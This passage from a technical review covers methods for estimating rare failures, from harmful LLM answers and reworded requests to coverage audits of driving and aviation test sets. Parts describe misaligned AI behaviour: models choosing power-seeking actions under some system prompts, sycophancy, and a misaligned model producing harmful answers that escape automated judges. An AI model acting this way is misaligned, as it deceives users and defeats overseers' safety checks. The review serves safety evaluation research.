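| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests with a harmful answer rose from five to over 230. The model tied with Qwen2.5-7B on greedy answers but did ten percentage points worse after 10,000 samples, so a test with one answer per request can rank models wrongly.

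The 74% is a share of requests, and a request counts the same whether it produced one harmful answer or 5,000. The share of answers that are harmful can behave very differently. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured both shares on 5,694 prompts from another safety benchmark. When they increased the number of answers per prompt from 5 to 150, the share of unsafe answers from Qwen 2.5 7B rose only from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the share stayed at 0.63% while the number of prompts rose from 84 to 290. Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the average share of unsafe answers, but they missed most of the prompts that produced an unsafe answer in the 150-answer test.

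The missed prompts were partly predictable. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a statistical model on the first five answers to each prompt and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's. For Qwen, choosing prompts similar to those that had already failed worked almost as well. A tester who can collect only a limited number of extra samples can therefore concentrate them on the prompts predicted to be most likely to fail.

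Counting requests that fail at least once also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to fail even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of Olmo's requests, so its error rate on Olmo's answers was probably no higher than about one in 50,000. The same error rate would account for about 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. However, the judge may make more mistakes on one model's writing style than on another's.

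### Importance sampling with a modified model

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling. Their proposal distribution was a modified copy of the model that produced harmful answers more often. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives its probability under either model, so they could give each harmful answer the usual weight. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The researchers compared candidate copies on a tenth of the requests, using a version of the cross-entropy method, and applied the best copy to all the requests.

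The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer draws to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. It also worked for two faults that appear in answers to innocent questions: sycophancy, in which the model tells users what they want to hear, and hallucination, in which it invents facts. The reduction in draws was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

The comparison with ordinary sampling is convincing only for fairly common failures. When the true probability is one in 1,000, 10,000 ordinary samples contain about ten harmful answers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.0005 to 0.0018. When it is one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that the samples contain no harmful answer, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests where that happened. The method also gives much smaller estimates, such as five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. That estimate may be correct,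 or the proposal distribution may have missed most of the real failures.

Small changes in wording had very large effects on the estimated probability of harm. The researchers used another model, Grok-3, to rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without designing the rewordings as attacks. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability was 0.00000013 in the original wording and 0.28 in the worst rewording. If users were equally likely to use each of the 26 versions, the average probability would be at least 1%, about 80,000 times that of the original. Even a perfect estimate of $Q(c)$ for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when people make the same request in their own words.

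Liu and colleagues compared importance sampling with their own method, the weighted ensemble, which is related to multilevel splitting and needs no proposal model. It samples from the original model, copies unfinished answers that look likely to turn harmful and drops some of the others. With 1,024 samples from Llama-3.1-8B, the importance-sampling estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129% for three kinds of harmful request. Estimates from the best version of the weighted ensemble were off by 14%, 16% and 26%.

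These results probably understate what importance sampling can do. For two of the three kinds of request, the modified model produced harmful answers less often than the original (2.34% against 2.59%, and 1.88% against 3.79%), so it was a poor proposal distribution. The failures were also not very rare. At a frequency of 2.59%, 1,024 ordinary samples already give a standard error of about 19% of the estimate, which leaves little room for improvement.

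### Events as rare as one in a billion

A test in the far tail needs events whose true probability researchers can find some other way. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, mostly used the appearance of a particular word in an answer. At every step, the model reports a probability for each possible next token, including those it does not choose. If $v$ is the target token, $y_{<\ell}$ the text before step $\ell$ and $p$ the original model, the probability that $v$ appears somewhere in the first $L$ tokens is

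$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_p\left[\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p(v \mid y_{<\ell})\,\mathbf{1}\{v \notin y_{<\ell}\}\right].$$

Every ordinary answer contributes to this average, even if it doesn't contain the word. The researchers could therefore estimate the probabilities of one-in-a-billion events to within about 1% without waiting for them to happen.

Their method, Iterative Unalignment, also samples from a modified copy of the model. It changes the copy in small steps that make the event more frequent, while a penalty keeps the copy close to the original. The reason for the penalty can be seen in the relative variance of an estimate from $N$ draws:

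$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)}{\mu^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right).$$

Here $r$ is the share of the copy's answers in which the event occurs, and $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the copy changes the probabilities of different routes to the event. It is zero when every route has become more likely by the same factor. In the glare example, half the draws failed, so the first term was 1, and the second was about 3.5. If a copy always produces the event by one unusual route, the first term is zero and the second is very large. Iterative Unalignment therefore strengthens the penalty whenever the weights become too unequal. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed weights cannot reveal a route that the copy never takes.

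Tests of the method covered 319 events with GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion. The accuracy target was for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million in 50-token answers from GPT-2, the method needed about 1,100 draws, compared with 92 million for plain Monte Carlo. The Monte Carlo figure is roughly $3/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the event's true probability, in line with the $3/n$ rule.

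Even counting the compute used to train the copy, plain Monte Carlo needed about 950 times as much compute as the method for these events, and 1,750 times as much for answers of 10 tokens. The ratio stayed above 800 at every accuracy level plotted for this range. The method loses this advantage for common events. For three words in a set order, with a probability of about one in 390, it used 59 times as much compute as plain Monte Carlo. At a probability of about one in 33,000, it used slightly less.

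*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics for the same purpose. It uses a score to steer a long series of small changes to whole answers. Yang and colleagues ran this method on their word events, with somewhat more computing time than they gave their own method, and it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

These are the best-verified results in the far tail, but a rare word is unusually easy to target because the method can use the model's own probability for the word as a guide long before the word appears. The model gives no such probability for an event like "the agent deletes important data". Yang and colleagues suggest targeting a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command, and then counting only the runs in which important data disappeared. In preliminary tests, the estimates grew less accurate as the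 gap between the substitute and the real event widened.

### Learned levels for subset simulation

Subset simulation also needs a graded score, because it approaches failure through a series of intermediate thresholds. For a car, the score can be the distance to the nearest vehicle, but a judge's verdict on an answer is usually yes or no. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns a score from examples. It passes each answer through a safety-checking model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, and records the model's internal activity as a list of 4,096 numbers. A smaller network compresses the list, and a formula called a ruler measures how close the result is to the compressed lists of known failures.

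A high score does not always mean harm, so the method corrects for the difference. If $A$ is the event that the score passes the final threshold and $T$ is a true failure, then

$$P(T) = P(A)\,\frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(A \mid T)}.$$

Suppose 0.2% of answers pass the threshold, 60% of those answers are real failures, and those answers include 75% of all real failures. The corrected estimate of the failure rate is 0.2% × 0.60/0.75, or 0.16%.

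In a test on images of handwritten digits, SCARCE's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of a standard version of subset simulation, which estimated the failure probability at more than twice its true value. A million random changes to each image provided a reliable reference for measuring the errors.

The language-model result is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues used recorded attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, of which 5% to 25% succeeded, and multiplied this rate by an assumed share of hostile users. With one hostile user in 1,000, the probability of harm falls to between one in 20,000 and one in 4,000. Harm is rare here only because of that multiplication, so the test did not require the method to find rare answers. The average error was 2.6%, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%.

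Part of the agreement may also come from the correction. The formula exactly reproduces the observed failure rate in a set of labelled answers if its two conditional probabilities come from that set. A correction calculated for one style of attack gave an error of about 42% when applied to another. Recalculating the correction with labelled examples of the new attack reduced the error to 2.9%. A tester who faces an unfamiliar kind of failure would not have those examples.

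A theorem also shows that, with 95% probability, SCARCE's estimate is at most 20 times the true value, even if the tester stops early. This limits how much the estimate can overstate the danger, but someone deciding whether to release a model needs a guarantee that the estimate is not far too low.

### Rare inputs

Some researchers turn off the randomness in a model's answers and study only rare inputs. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated how often a random input makes a given token the model's first choice, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched among inputs often found no such input and returned an estimate of zero. A method that recombined the model's internal activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method usually did better when errors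 in both directions mattered equally, but the recombining method could do better when underestimates counted as much worse. All the models tested were tiny, with one to four layers.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies subset simulation to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method needs only a model's answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial systems, whereas the importance-sampling methods need access to the model's internal workings. It turns random numbers into strings of tokens, uses them as prompts, and looks for wasteful behaviour, mainly answers that are far too long. As few as 200 queries were enough for an estimate. But the probabilities apply to these artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

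Both studies use an invented $p(c)$, so it is known exactly. OpenAI has replayed real conversations to get closer to the actual mix of requests, but Eshra and colleagues note that counting failures directly in this way loses precision when they are very rare.

### Forecasts from extreme value theory

A developer may be able to test 1,000 requests before release and then receive millions. Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that uses a small sample to estimate the extremes of a much larger one. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three standard patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. If researchers know which pattern applies, they can fit it to the largest values observed and extend it to larger samples.

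Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied the idea to $Q(c)$. They first convert each request's probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln Q)$. They assume that the scores have a Gumbel tail, in which the share of requests scoring above $\psi$ shrinks exponentially:

$$\ln \Pr(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

with $a$ negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. The riskiest of $n$ requests should lie near the point where the share is $1/n$. Solving for its probability $Q_n$ gives

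$$-\ln Q_n \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where $k = -1/a$ and $C = e^{b/a}$. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests therefore multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same fraction.

For example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so it is multiplied by two-thirds. Multiplying by two-thirds for each further tenfold increase in requests gives exponents of −2.67 and −1.78, so the riskiest of 10,000 requests should produce a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60. A tester who took one answer to each of the first 1,000 requests would probably have seen no harmful answers.

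The forecast is sensitive to its few starting values. Changing the exponent for 1,000 requests from −4 to −4.5 would change the forecast for 100,000 requests from once in 60 attempts to once in 340.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with results from much larger sets. Most tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because calculating that doesn't require generating thousands of answers. A second set of tests measured whether different system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, would lead it to choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. The table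 shows average errors as factors, converted from a logarithmic scale. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores, while the method fits a line to the highest ones.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, extreme value method | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any request | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of requests above a set probability* | factor of 6 | factor of 11,000 |
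| Chance of at least one harmful answer* | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |
| Share of system prompts leading to misaligned choices | factor of 11 | factor of 13,000 |

*Forecasts from 1,000 requests.

The method clearly beats the baseline, but a factor of 50 is a large error. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of these misses involved tiny probabilities, where even a large factor makes little practical difference. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline, so most errors were on the cautious side.

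A smaller test was closer to real use. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests and checked them for key words. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average factor of only 1.5. The researchers had picked substances for which no request in a sample of 100 succeeded more than half the time. Forecasts of whether any request in the larger set would do so were correct three times out of four.

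The largest sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the evaluation. Going from 1,000 requests to 2.5 billion would be a factor of 2.5 million, and nobody has checked whether the relationship stays linear that far. Jones and colleagues also assume that later requests resemble earlier ones, but attackers reword requests that fail, and the results of Angell and colleagues show how much rewording can matter.

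Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast using their own estimates of $Q(c)$, which avoids relying on one fixed sentence. They used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the larger set was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one. They describe the split as random, so many requests probably had rewordings in both sets.

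### The judge's error rate

All these methods estimate how often a judge flags an answer, whether the judge is a language model or a list of key words. If the judge catches a share $s$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe ones, then

$$P_{\text{flagged}} = s\,P_{\text{harm}} + f\,(1-P_{\text{harm}}).$$

If one answer in a million is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, the estimated rate of harm will be about 100 times too high. A more efficient sampling method would only produce the same wrong estimate faster. The judge's false-positive rate therefore limits how small a probability anyone can measure.

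Published checks of judges are far too small to show whether $f$ is that low. One of the Broadwaters scored 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 80% of them. Of the answers the judge labeled unsafe, 81% were unsafe by the human score. But nearly half of the 200 answers were unsafe, whereas the judge labeled fewer than 1% of Gemma's answers unsafe in the main test. When real failures are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the answers the judge flags.

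Testers can reduce this problem by reading the flagged answers themselves, starting with those with the largest weights. An importance-sampling run of 1,000 draws produces at most 1,000 flagged answers per request. Reading them does not reveal harm that the judge missed. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that escape detection, in which case $s$ would be lowest for the failures that matter most.

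The definition of harm can also change after a test. Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a small model's stories counted as toxic, then reused samples drawn for the original definition. The error of the importance-sampling estimate grew from 3% to 58%, because its proposal distribution had concentrated on the most toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones that now counted. Three of the four versions of the weighted ensemble kept their error within about 2%, because their samples came from the original model.

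### Long agent tasks

Language models increasingly work as agents, which take many steps and use tools such as a file system or a web browser. If each step had an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, a 1,000-step task would fail about once in 1,000 attempts.

Importance sampling gets harder as the text gets longer, just as it did when a simulated drive had more random inputs. If each token multiplied the average squared weight by 1.01, that average would be 1.6 after 50 tokens, about 21,000 after 1,000, and about $10^{43}$ after 10,000. Iterative Unalignment kept most of its advantage as outputs grew from 10 to 50 tokens, but an agent can write thousands.

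Users and tools add further randomness. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to conversations by adding a simulated user, but they have not yet tested this. The simulated user behaves the same way with both versions of the model, so its probabilities cancel out of the weights. The estimate would then hold for simulated users.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) examines workflows with many steps. It compares a new method for making agents safer with several alternatives, using four language models and an automatic scorer that rates the risk of each step. High risk scores were much less common with the new method. Because the scorer rates risk and does not count harmful events, the result does not show how often an agent would, for instance, delete the wrong files. To measure that, testers would first have to define the event precisely.

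## Audits of what a test set contains

An audit compares the contents of a test set with the operational design domain. Unlike the methods described so far, it does not involve running the component. It takes little effort because it needs only the labels that describe each image or scene, and it can show that a test could not have exposed a particular weakness.

The auditor lists the domain's attributes, such as weather, time of day and road type, and the values each can take. The auditor then counts how often each value and combination of values appears in the test set. The team can collect or generate data to fill the gaps.

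The list of attributes to audit can be based on an existing model. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), which compares urban driving datasets, starts from a six-layer model that covers the road, roadside structures, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information. The model mostly leaves out the car itself, so the paper adds the car's capabilities. Some attributes are hard to audit because the datasets do not record them. If the labels do not include whether the road was wet, someone has to look at every image or leave that attribute out.

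### Counting pairs

Ten attributes with four values each have $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ full combinations, more than most teams could collect and label. The number of pairs is far smaller. There are 45 ways to choose two attributes from ten, and each choice has 16 combinations of values:

$$\binom{10}{2}\times 4^2 = 45 \times 16 = 720.$$

In *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, Lanus and Freeman describe a small dataset containing an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl. It records whether each animal has hair, whether it bears live young, and whether it lives in the ocean or the woods. Three attributes with two values each make 12 pairs of values, and the four animals cover ten of them. The missing pairs are an animal with hair that does not bear live young, and an ocean animal that does not bear live young. The coverage score of 10/12 counts both gaps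 equally, although few animals besides the platypus would fill the first and most fish would fill the second.

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, generalised this count to *k*-projection coverage, where *k* is the number of attributes considered together. Let $\Delta$ be a choice of $k$ attributes, $c$ one combination of their values, $N_\Delta(c)$ the number of test images that show it and $W_\Delta(c)$ the number that the auditor requires. Then

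$$\text{coverage}_k = \frac{\sum_\Delta \sum_c \min\{N_\Delta(c),\,W_\Delta(c)\}}{\sum_\Delta \sum_c W_\Delta(c)}.$$

With $k=2$ and $W=1$, this is the share of pairs that appear at least once. Rules can remove impossible combinations from the count. An automatic search for gaps might also turn up combinations that are possible but very unlikely, such as Sahu and Carlan's example of sunshine with snow and a rainbow. Someone has to decide whether such cases are worth collecting.

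Covering only pairs or triples of values, rather than full combinations, saves more as the number of attributes grows. For 20 attributes with three values each, Cheng and colleagues count about 3.5 billion full combinations and 1,710 pairs. They also count 10,260 triples, but the correct number is 30,780, because each set of three attributes has 27 combinations of values and they counted only nine.

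Pairs are also easy to cover. Each image in the ten-attribute example shows 45 pairs, so covering all 720 takes at least 16 images, and a few dozen well-chosen ones are enough. But those few dozen contain less than 0.01% of the possible combinations of all ten attributes. A failure that needs three conditions together, such as snow, low sun and a sign partly behind a tree, could easily be missed at 100% pair coverage.

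With $W=1$, a single image covers a pair, which is very little evidence. Larger weights can correct this. Suppose the auditor wants 100 images of every pair, so that finding no errors among them would put the error rate for that pair below 3% by the $3/n$ rule. The test set then needs at least 1,600 images, and more in practice, because real images are not evenly distributed over the pairs.

### A large dataset with few combinations

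When a domain has only a few attributes, an auditor can count combinations of all of them. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center did this in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026) for a neural network that advises pilots on avoiding mid-air collisions. They had 1.97 million rows of simulated encounters. They divided the difference in altitude into 100 ranges, the aircraft's own vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60, which makes 192,000 combinations.

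The data covered 6,455 of the combinations, or 3.36%. Each covered combination had about 300 rows on average.

The researchers then removed encounters that could not lead to a collision. In these scenarios the other aircraft flies level. With ten seconds left, an aircraft climbing or descending at the maximum of 3,200 feet per minute covers 533 feet, so it cannot come within 100 feet of another that starts more than 633 feet above or below it. Removing such cases, and those where the aircraft were already moving apart, left 76,416 combinations, of which the data covered 2,001 (2.62%). More than two-thirds of the 6,455 combinations that the data had originally covered were among those removed.

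The low figure is unsurprising because the data came from earlier projects that had not aimed at coverage. The list of about 74,000 missing combinations is more useful, since engineers can turn it into new simulations. However, the list is simplified. It leaves out the other aircraft's vertical speed and the system's own previous advice, both of which the system takes into account. Including them would have produced 55 million combinations. A fault that depends on the previous advice could therefore go undetected even if engineers simulated every missing combination on the list. Stefani and colleagues call coverage "necessary but not sufficient", because a combination counts as covered whether or not the network behaves correctly in it.

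### Fog on the railway and snow on the stop sign

A test set can also score high in an audit while lacking an ordinary condition. Sahu and Carlan examined a model that marks out the track in images taken from the front of trains and trams. They trained it on 4,200 images and tested it on 1,000. The test set contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, a coverage of 99.7%.

The weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy. Fog was not among them, so its absence did not lower the test set's score. When Sahu and Carlan added synthetic fog to all the test images, the model's mean intersection over union, a measure of segmentation accuracy, fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. For each class, this measure divides the number of pixels assigned to the class in both the model's output and the correct answer by the number assigned to it in either, then averages the results over the classes. The images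 were otherwise the same, so the synthetic fog caused the drop, though real fog might have a larger or smaller effect.

The test set in the stop-sign study had no label for snow, and adding synthetic snow raised the share of missed signs from 3.33% to 32.6%. Both test sets seemed adequate until someone thought of a condition missing from them.

Listing fog would not have lowered the railway set's coverage much either. In the example with ten attributes, suppose a test set covers all 720 pairs and the auditor then adds fog as a fifth kind of weather. That creates 36 new pairs, none of them in the test set, and coverage falls from 100% to 95.2%. A manager who accepts anything above 95% would approve a test set with no foggy images. The list of missing pairs is more informative than the percentage because fog would appear in it 36 times.

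### Finding what the list leaves out

An auditor can also check the catalogue of scenarios against the recorded data. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two kinds of coverage defined by de Gelder and colleagues. Type I is the share of the operational design domain that the recorded scenarios cover. Type II is the share of the driving data that fits the auditor's catalogue. If 3% of recorded drives fit no category, the catalogue is incomplete, and the auditor can use those drives to decide what to add. This check works only for conditions that someone has recorded, so a railway that had never sent out a camera in fog could score 100% on Type II even if its catalogue omitted fog.

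A hazard checklist can supply conditions that nobody has recorded. CV-HAZOP, published by Zendel and colleagues in 2015, adapts a method for finding hazards in chemical plants. The analyst lists the parameters of each part of the imaging process, such as the light source, the air, the object and the camera. The analyst then combines every parameter with guide words such as "more", "less" and "no", and works out what each combination would do to the image. Sahu and Carlan give the example of light intensity with the guide word "more", which suggests overexposed objects. Similarly, air transparency with "less" suggests fog.

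An auditor can use the finished catalogue as a checklist and count how many of its conditions the test set contains. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) discusses this use and warns that systematic testing again leads to a very large number of combinations, so the auditor would probably have to count pairs of hazards.

The catalogue describes what can go wrong with an image, but a particular model may handle many of these problems. Sahu and Carlan's experiments with artificial fog, snow and sensor noise, all typical hazards of this kind, offer some indirect evidence that such entries matter. Sensor noise reduced the railway model's score from 57.89% to below 5%. But three disturbances, chosen by researchers looking for weaknesses, cannot show how well a whole catalogue predicts failures. A checklist is also unlikely to include triggers that mean nothing to a person,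 such as slightly odd light that makes a model misread a clean sign.

### Gaps in the training data

A gap in the test set is more worrying if the training data have the same gap. Lanus and Freeman describe a model trained to recognise aircraft in satellite images of Southern California, which did worse on images of Northern California. A model trained on northern images showed no such drop on southern ones. The northern images covered 10% more of the attribute pairs found in the south than the southern images did of those found in the north. The two regions could differ in many other ways, but in a test with altered images of handwritten digits, accuracy was also higher on images whose combinations of attributes had all appeared in training.

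An auditor can list the pairs that occur in the domain but not in the training set, and collect test images of those first. The list can also help in choosing images to add to the training data. In another study that Lanus and Freeman cite, researchers added a small number of images from the new region, and choosing them to fill gaps gave higher accuracy than choosing the same number at random.

These comparisons are useful only for attributes that affect the model. To find out which do, researchers can leave one combination out of the training data, train a new model on the same amount of data, and compare its errors on images with and without that combination. For aircraft in satellite images, the resolution, the type of landscape and the hour of day affected both the share of detections that were correct and the share of aircraft detected. Season affected only the share of aircraft detected.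 The maximum camera angle affected neither, so gaps in the camera angles covered would not matter. The method takes a lot of computation, because testing all 720 pairs in the earlier example would mean training 720 models.

### Neuron coverage

All these audits rely on labels that people chose. Other measures use the model's internal activity, in the hope of finding gaps that nobody could describe in words. The first was neuron coverage, introduced in 2017 with the tool DeepXplore. A neuron is one of the small calculating units of a neural network, and its output for a given input is its activation. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a set threshold for at least one test input. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where engineers measure the share of program lines that their tests execute. Later versions divide each neuron's range of activations into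 sections, or count combinations of neurons.

Sahu and Carlan used a version that counts pairs of neurons, much as they had counted pairs of labels. They altered images of stop signs to produce the activation patterns that the test set lacked, and the model missed 98.33% of the signs in the new images. But a search that changes pixels to produce unusual activations may create images that no camera would record, and Sahu and Carlan advise checking whether artificially created defects could occur in the operational design domain.

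Their experiment with a runtime monitor is more persuasive. The monitor flags images with unfamiliar activation patterns while the system is in use. The model missed 7.9% of the snowy signs that the monitor let through, compared with 32.6% of all snowy signs, so unfamiliar patterns were associated with errors. However, to reduce the miss rate that far, the monitor must have rejected at least 27% of the snowy signs, and more if the model would have got any of those signs right.

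Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that a test set's coverage is separate from its ability to reveal faults. A test set made only of edge cases may expose many faults while covering little of the model's normal behaviour, and a broad set of easy images may cover much of that behaviour but expose few faults.

Kim and colleagues also found a flaw in a prominent newer measure, neural coverage (NLC), which rises with the variance of the neurons' activations. If two images give one neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two images with activations of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so a larger test set gets a lower score. The designers of NLC avoided this by ignoring any images that would reduce the score, but this makes the score depend on the order in which images are added. Starting with the +5 and −5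 images gives a final score of 62.5, while starting with the other two gives 100. In experiments with real models, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. Two of the critics, Kim and Yoo, helped develop the rival surprise measures, though readers can check the arithmetic in this example themselves.

### Surprise

A surprise measure compares the activations that an input produces with those the model produced on its training data. *MetaSel* (2025) describes three versions. One uses the straight-line distance to activations seen in training. Another estimates how probable the activations are, given the training data. A third uses the Mahalanobis distance,

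$$d(x) = \sqrt{(a(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a(x)-\mu)},$$

where $a(x)$ is the list of activations for input $x$, $\mu$ is their average over the training data and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much the neurons vary and how far they vary together.

Suppose two neurons usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. An image that raises both by one standard deviation has a distance of about 1.0. An image that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount has a distance of about 4.5, because the combination is unusual even though each neuron's activation is ordinary by itself.

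The evidence on whether surprise predicts errors is mixed. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which neither coverage nor surprise measures correlated with fault detection. In *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025), however, two surprise-based methods did best at finding many different kinds of mistake. That comparison used images of digits and clothing that an algorithm had altered to deceive the model, so the result may not hold for natural images.

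Work by Li and colleagues may explain part of the disagreement. An input can be hard because it is unlike the training data, or because it lies between two classes, such as a dirty sign that could be either of two types. A measure of surprise alone would miss the dirty sign if the training data contained many like it. Their method uses both factors to rank images for people to label. In 18 comparisons with 23 other methods, it ranked first 14 times and second four times at placing the model's errors early in the queue. The researchers were testing their own method, but the result suggests that surprise is useful as one part of a score.

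Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison, *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*. They tested 15 ways of selecting test inputs, including neuron coverage and surprise, in 1,640 experimental scenarios with images, text and Android apps. They judged each method on finding errors, estimating the model's accuracy and choosing data for retraining. Methods that favour varied inputs, among which they include neuron coverage, estimated accuracy better than methods designed to do so. The best methods for finding errors were slower.

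These studies define a fault as a wrong output on a test dataset, not a near miss on the road. Zhang and colleagues warn that many wrong outputs can share one cause, so they also grouped similar errors and counted the groups. For a safety engineer, neuron and surprise measures are probably most useful for deciding which unlabelled images to look at first. The evidence does not support approving a component on the basis of such a coverage score.

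### Reweighting a set rich in hard cases

An audit usually leads a team to add difficult images, after which the average score no longer reflects performance in normal use. Suppose a model makes errors on 2% of clear images and 30% of foggy ones. If half the test images are foggy but only 1% of real use takes place in fog, the error rate will be 16% on the test set and about 2.3% in real use.

| | Error rate | Share of test set | Added to test score | Share of real use | Added to real error rate |
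|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2% | 50% | 1.00% | 99% | 1.98% |
| Fog | 30% | 50% | 15.00% | 1% | 0.30% |
| **Total** | | | **16.00%** | | **2.28%** |

The raw score overstates the error rate in use by a factor of seven. The correction multiplies each condition's error rate $e_s$ by its operational share $p_s$:

$$e_{\text{use}} = \sum_s p_s\,e_s.$$

This is importance sampling again. Each foggy image gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each clear image gets 0.99/0.5, or 1.98.

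The enriched set is worth the extra step because it gives a much more precise estimate of the error rate in fog. Among 1,000 images drawn at their natural frequency, about ten would show fog, and the estimated error rate in fog would have a standard error of 14 percentage points. With 500 foggy images, that standard error falls to about 2 points. The estimate of the overall error rate becomes slightly less precise, with its standard error rising from about 0.5 to 0.6 points, because fewer images are clear.

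Reweighting needs a reliable estimate of fog's share of real use, perhaps from a sample of live traffic. If that share is 3%, the real error rate is 2.84%. Reweighting also corrects only for the attributes that the team weights. If most of the foggy test images show dense fog and real fog is usually thin, the 30% error rate for fog is wrong. And if the test set's fog all occurs at midday while real fog is most common at dawn, the team has to weight the combinations of fog and time of day.

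The team must also know how the images got into the set. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares several sampling designs that pick risky inputs more often than other inputs and still give unbiased estimates. The estimates are unbiased because the tester knows each input's chance of selection. That chance is unknown for interesting failures that an engineer adds by hand, so those images should stay out of the estimate, though they are still useful as separate tests.

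### Complete sets and representative sets

Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires test data to be both complete and representative. A test set is complete if it covers the combinations in the domain, and representative if the conditions occur in the prescribed proportions. The guidance does not set numerical limits for these properties. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes numerical limits for representativeness.

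They rejected the chi-squared test, a standard check of whether data fit an expected distribution, because it is unsuitable for very large datasets. If fog should make up 1% of the images but makes up 1.1%, a set of 10,000 images passes at the usual 5% level and a set of a million fails badly, even though the mismatch is the same and hardly matters in either case.

They instead used measures of the size of the mismatch, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in the cross-entropy method. They suggested treating values below 0.05 as excellent, 0.05 to 0.15 as good, and 0.5 or more as a failure.

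In the fog example, the half-fog test set has a divergence of 0.64 and fails. A test set with no fog has a divergence of 0.08, using the small floor value that Stefani and colleagues assign to empty categories, and counts as good. Leaving out a condition that makes up 1% of use has little effect on the measure. Their procedure then includes a separate completeness check, which would catch the missing fog, but a team that ran only the representativeness check could approve the worse test set.

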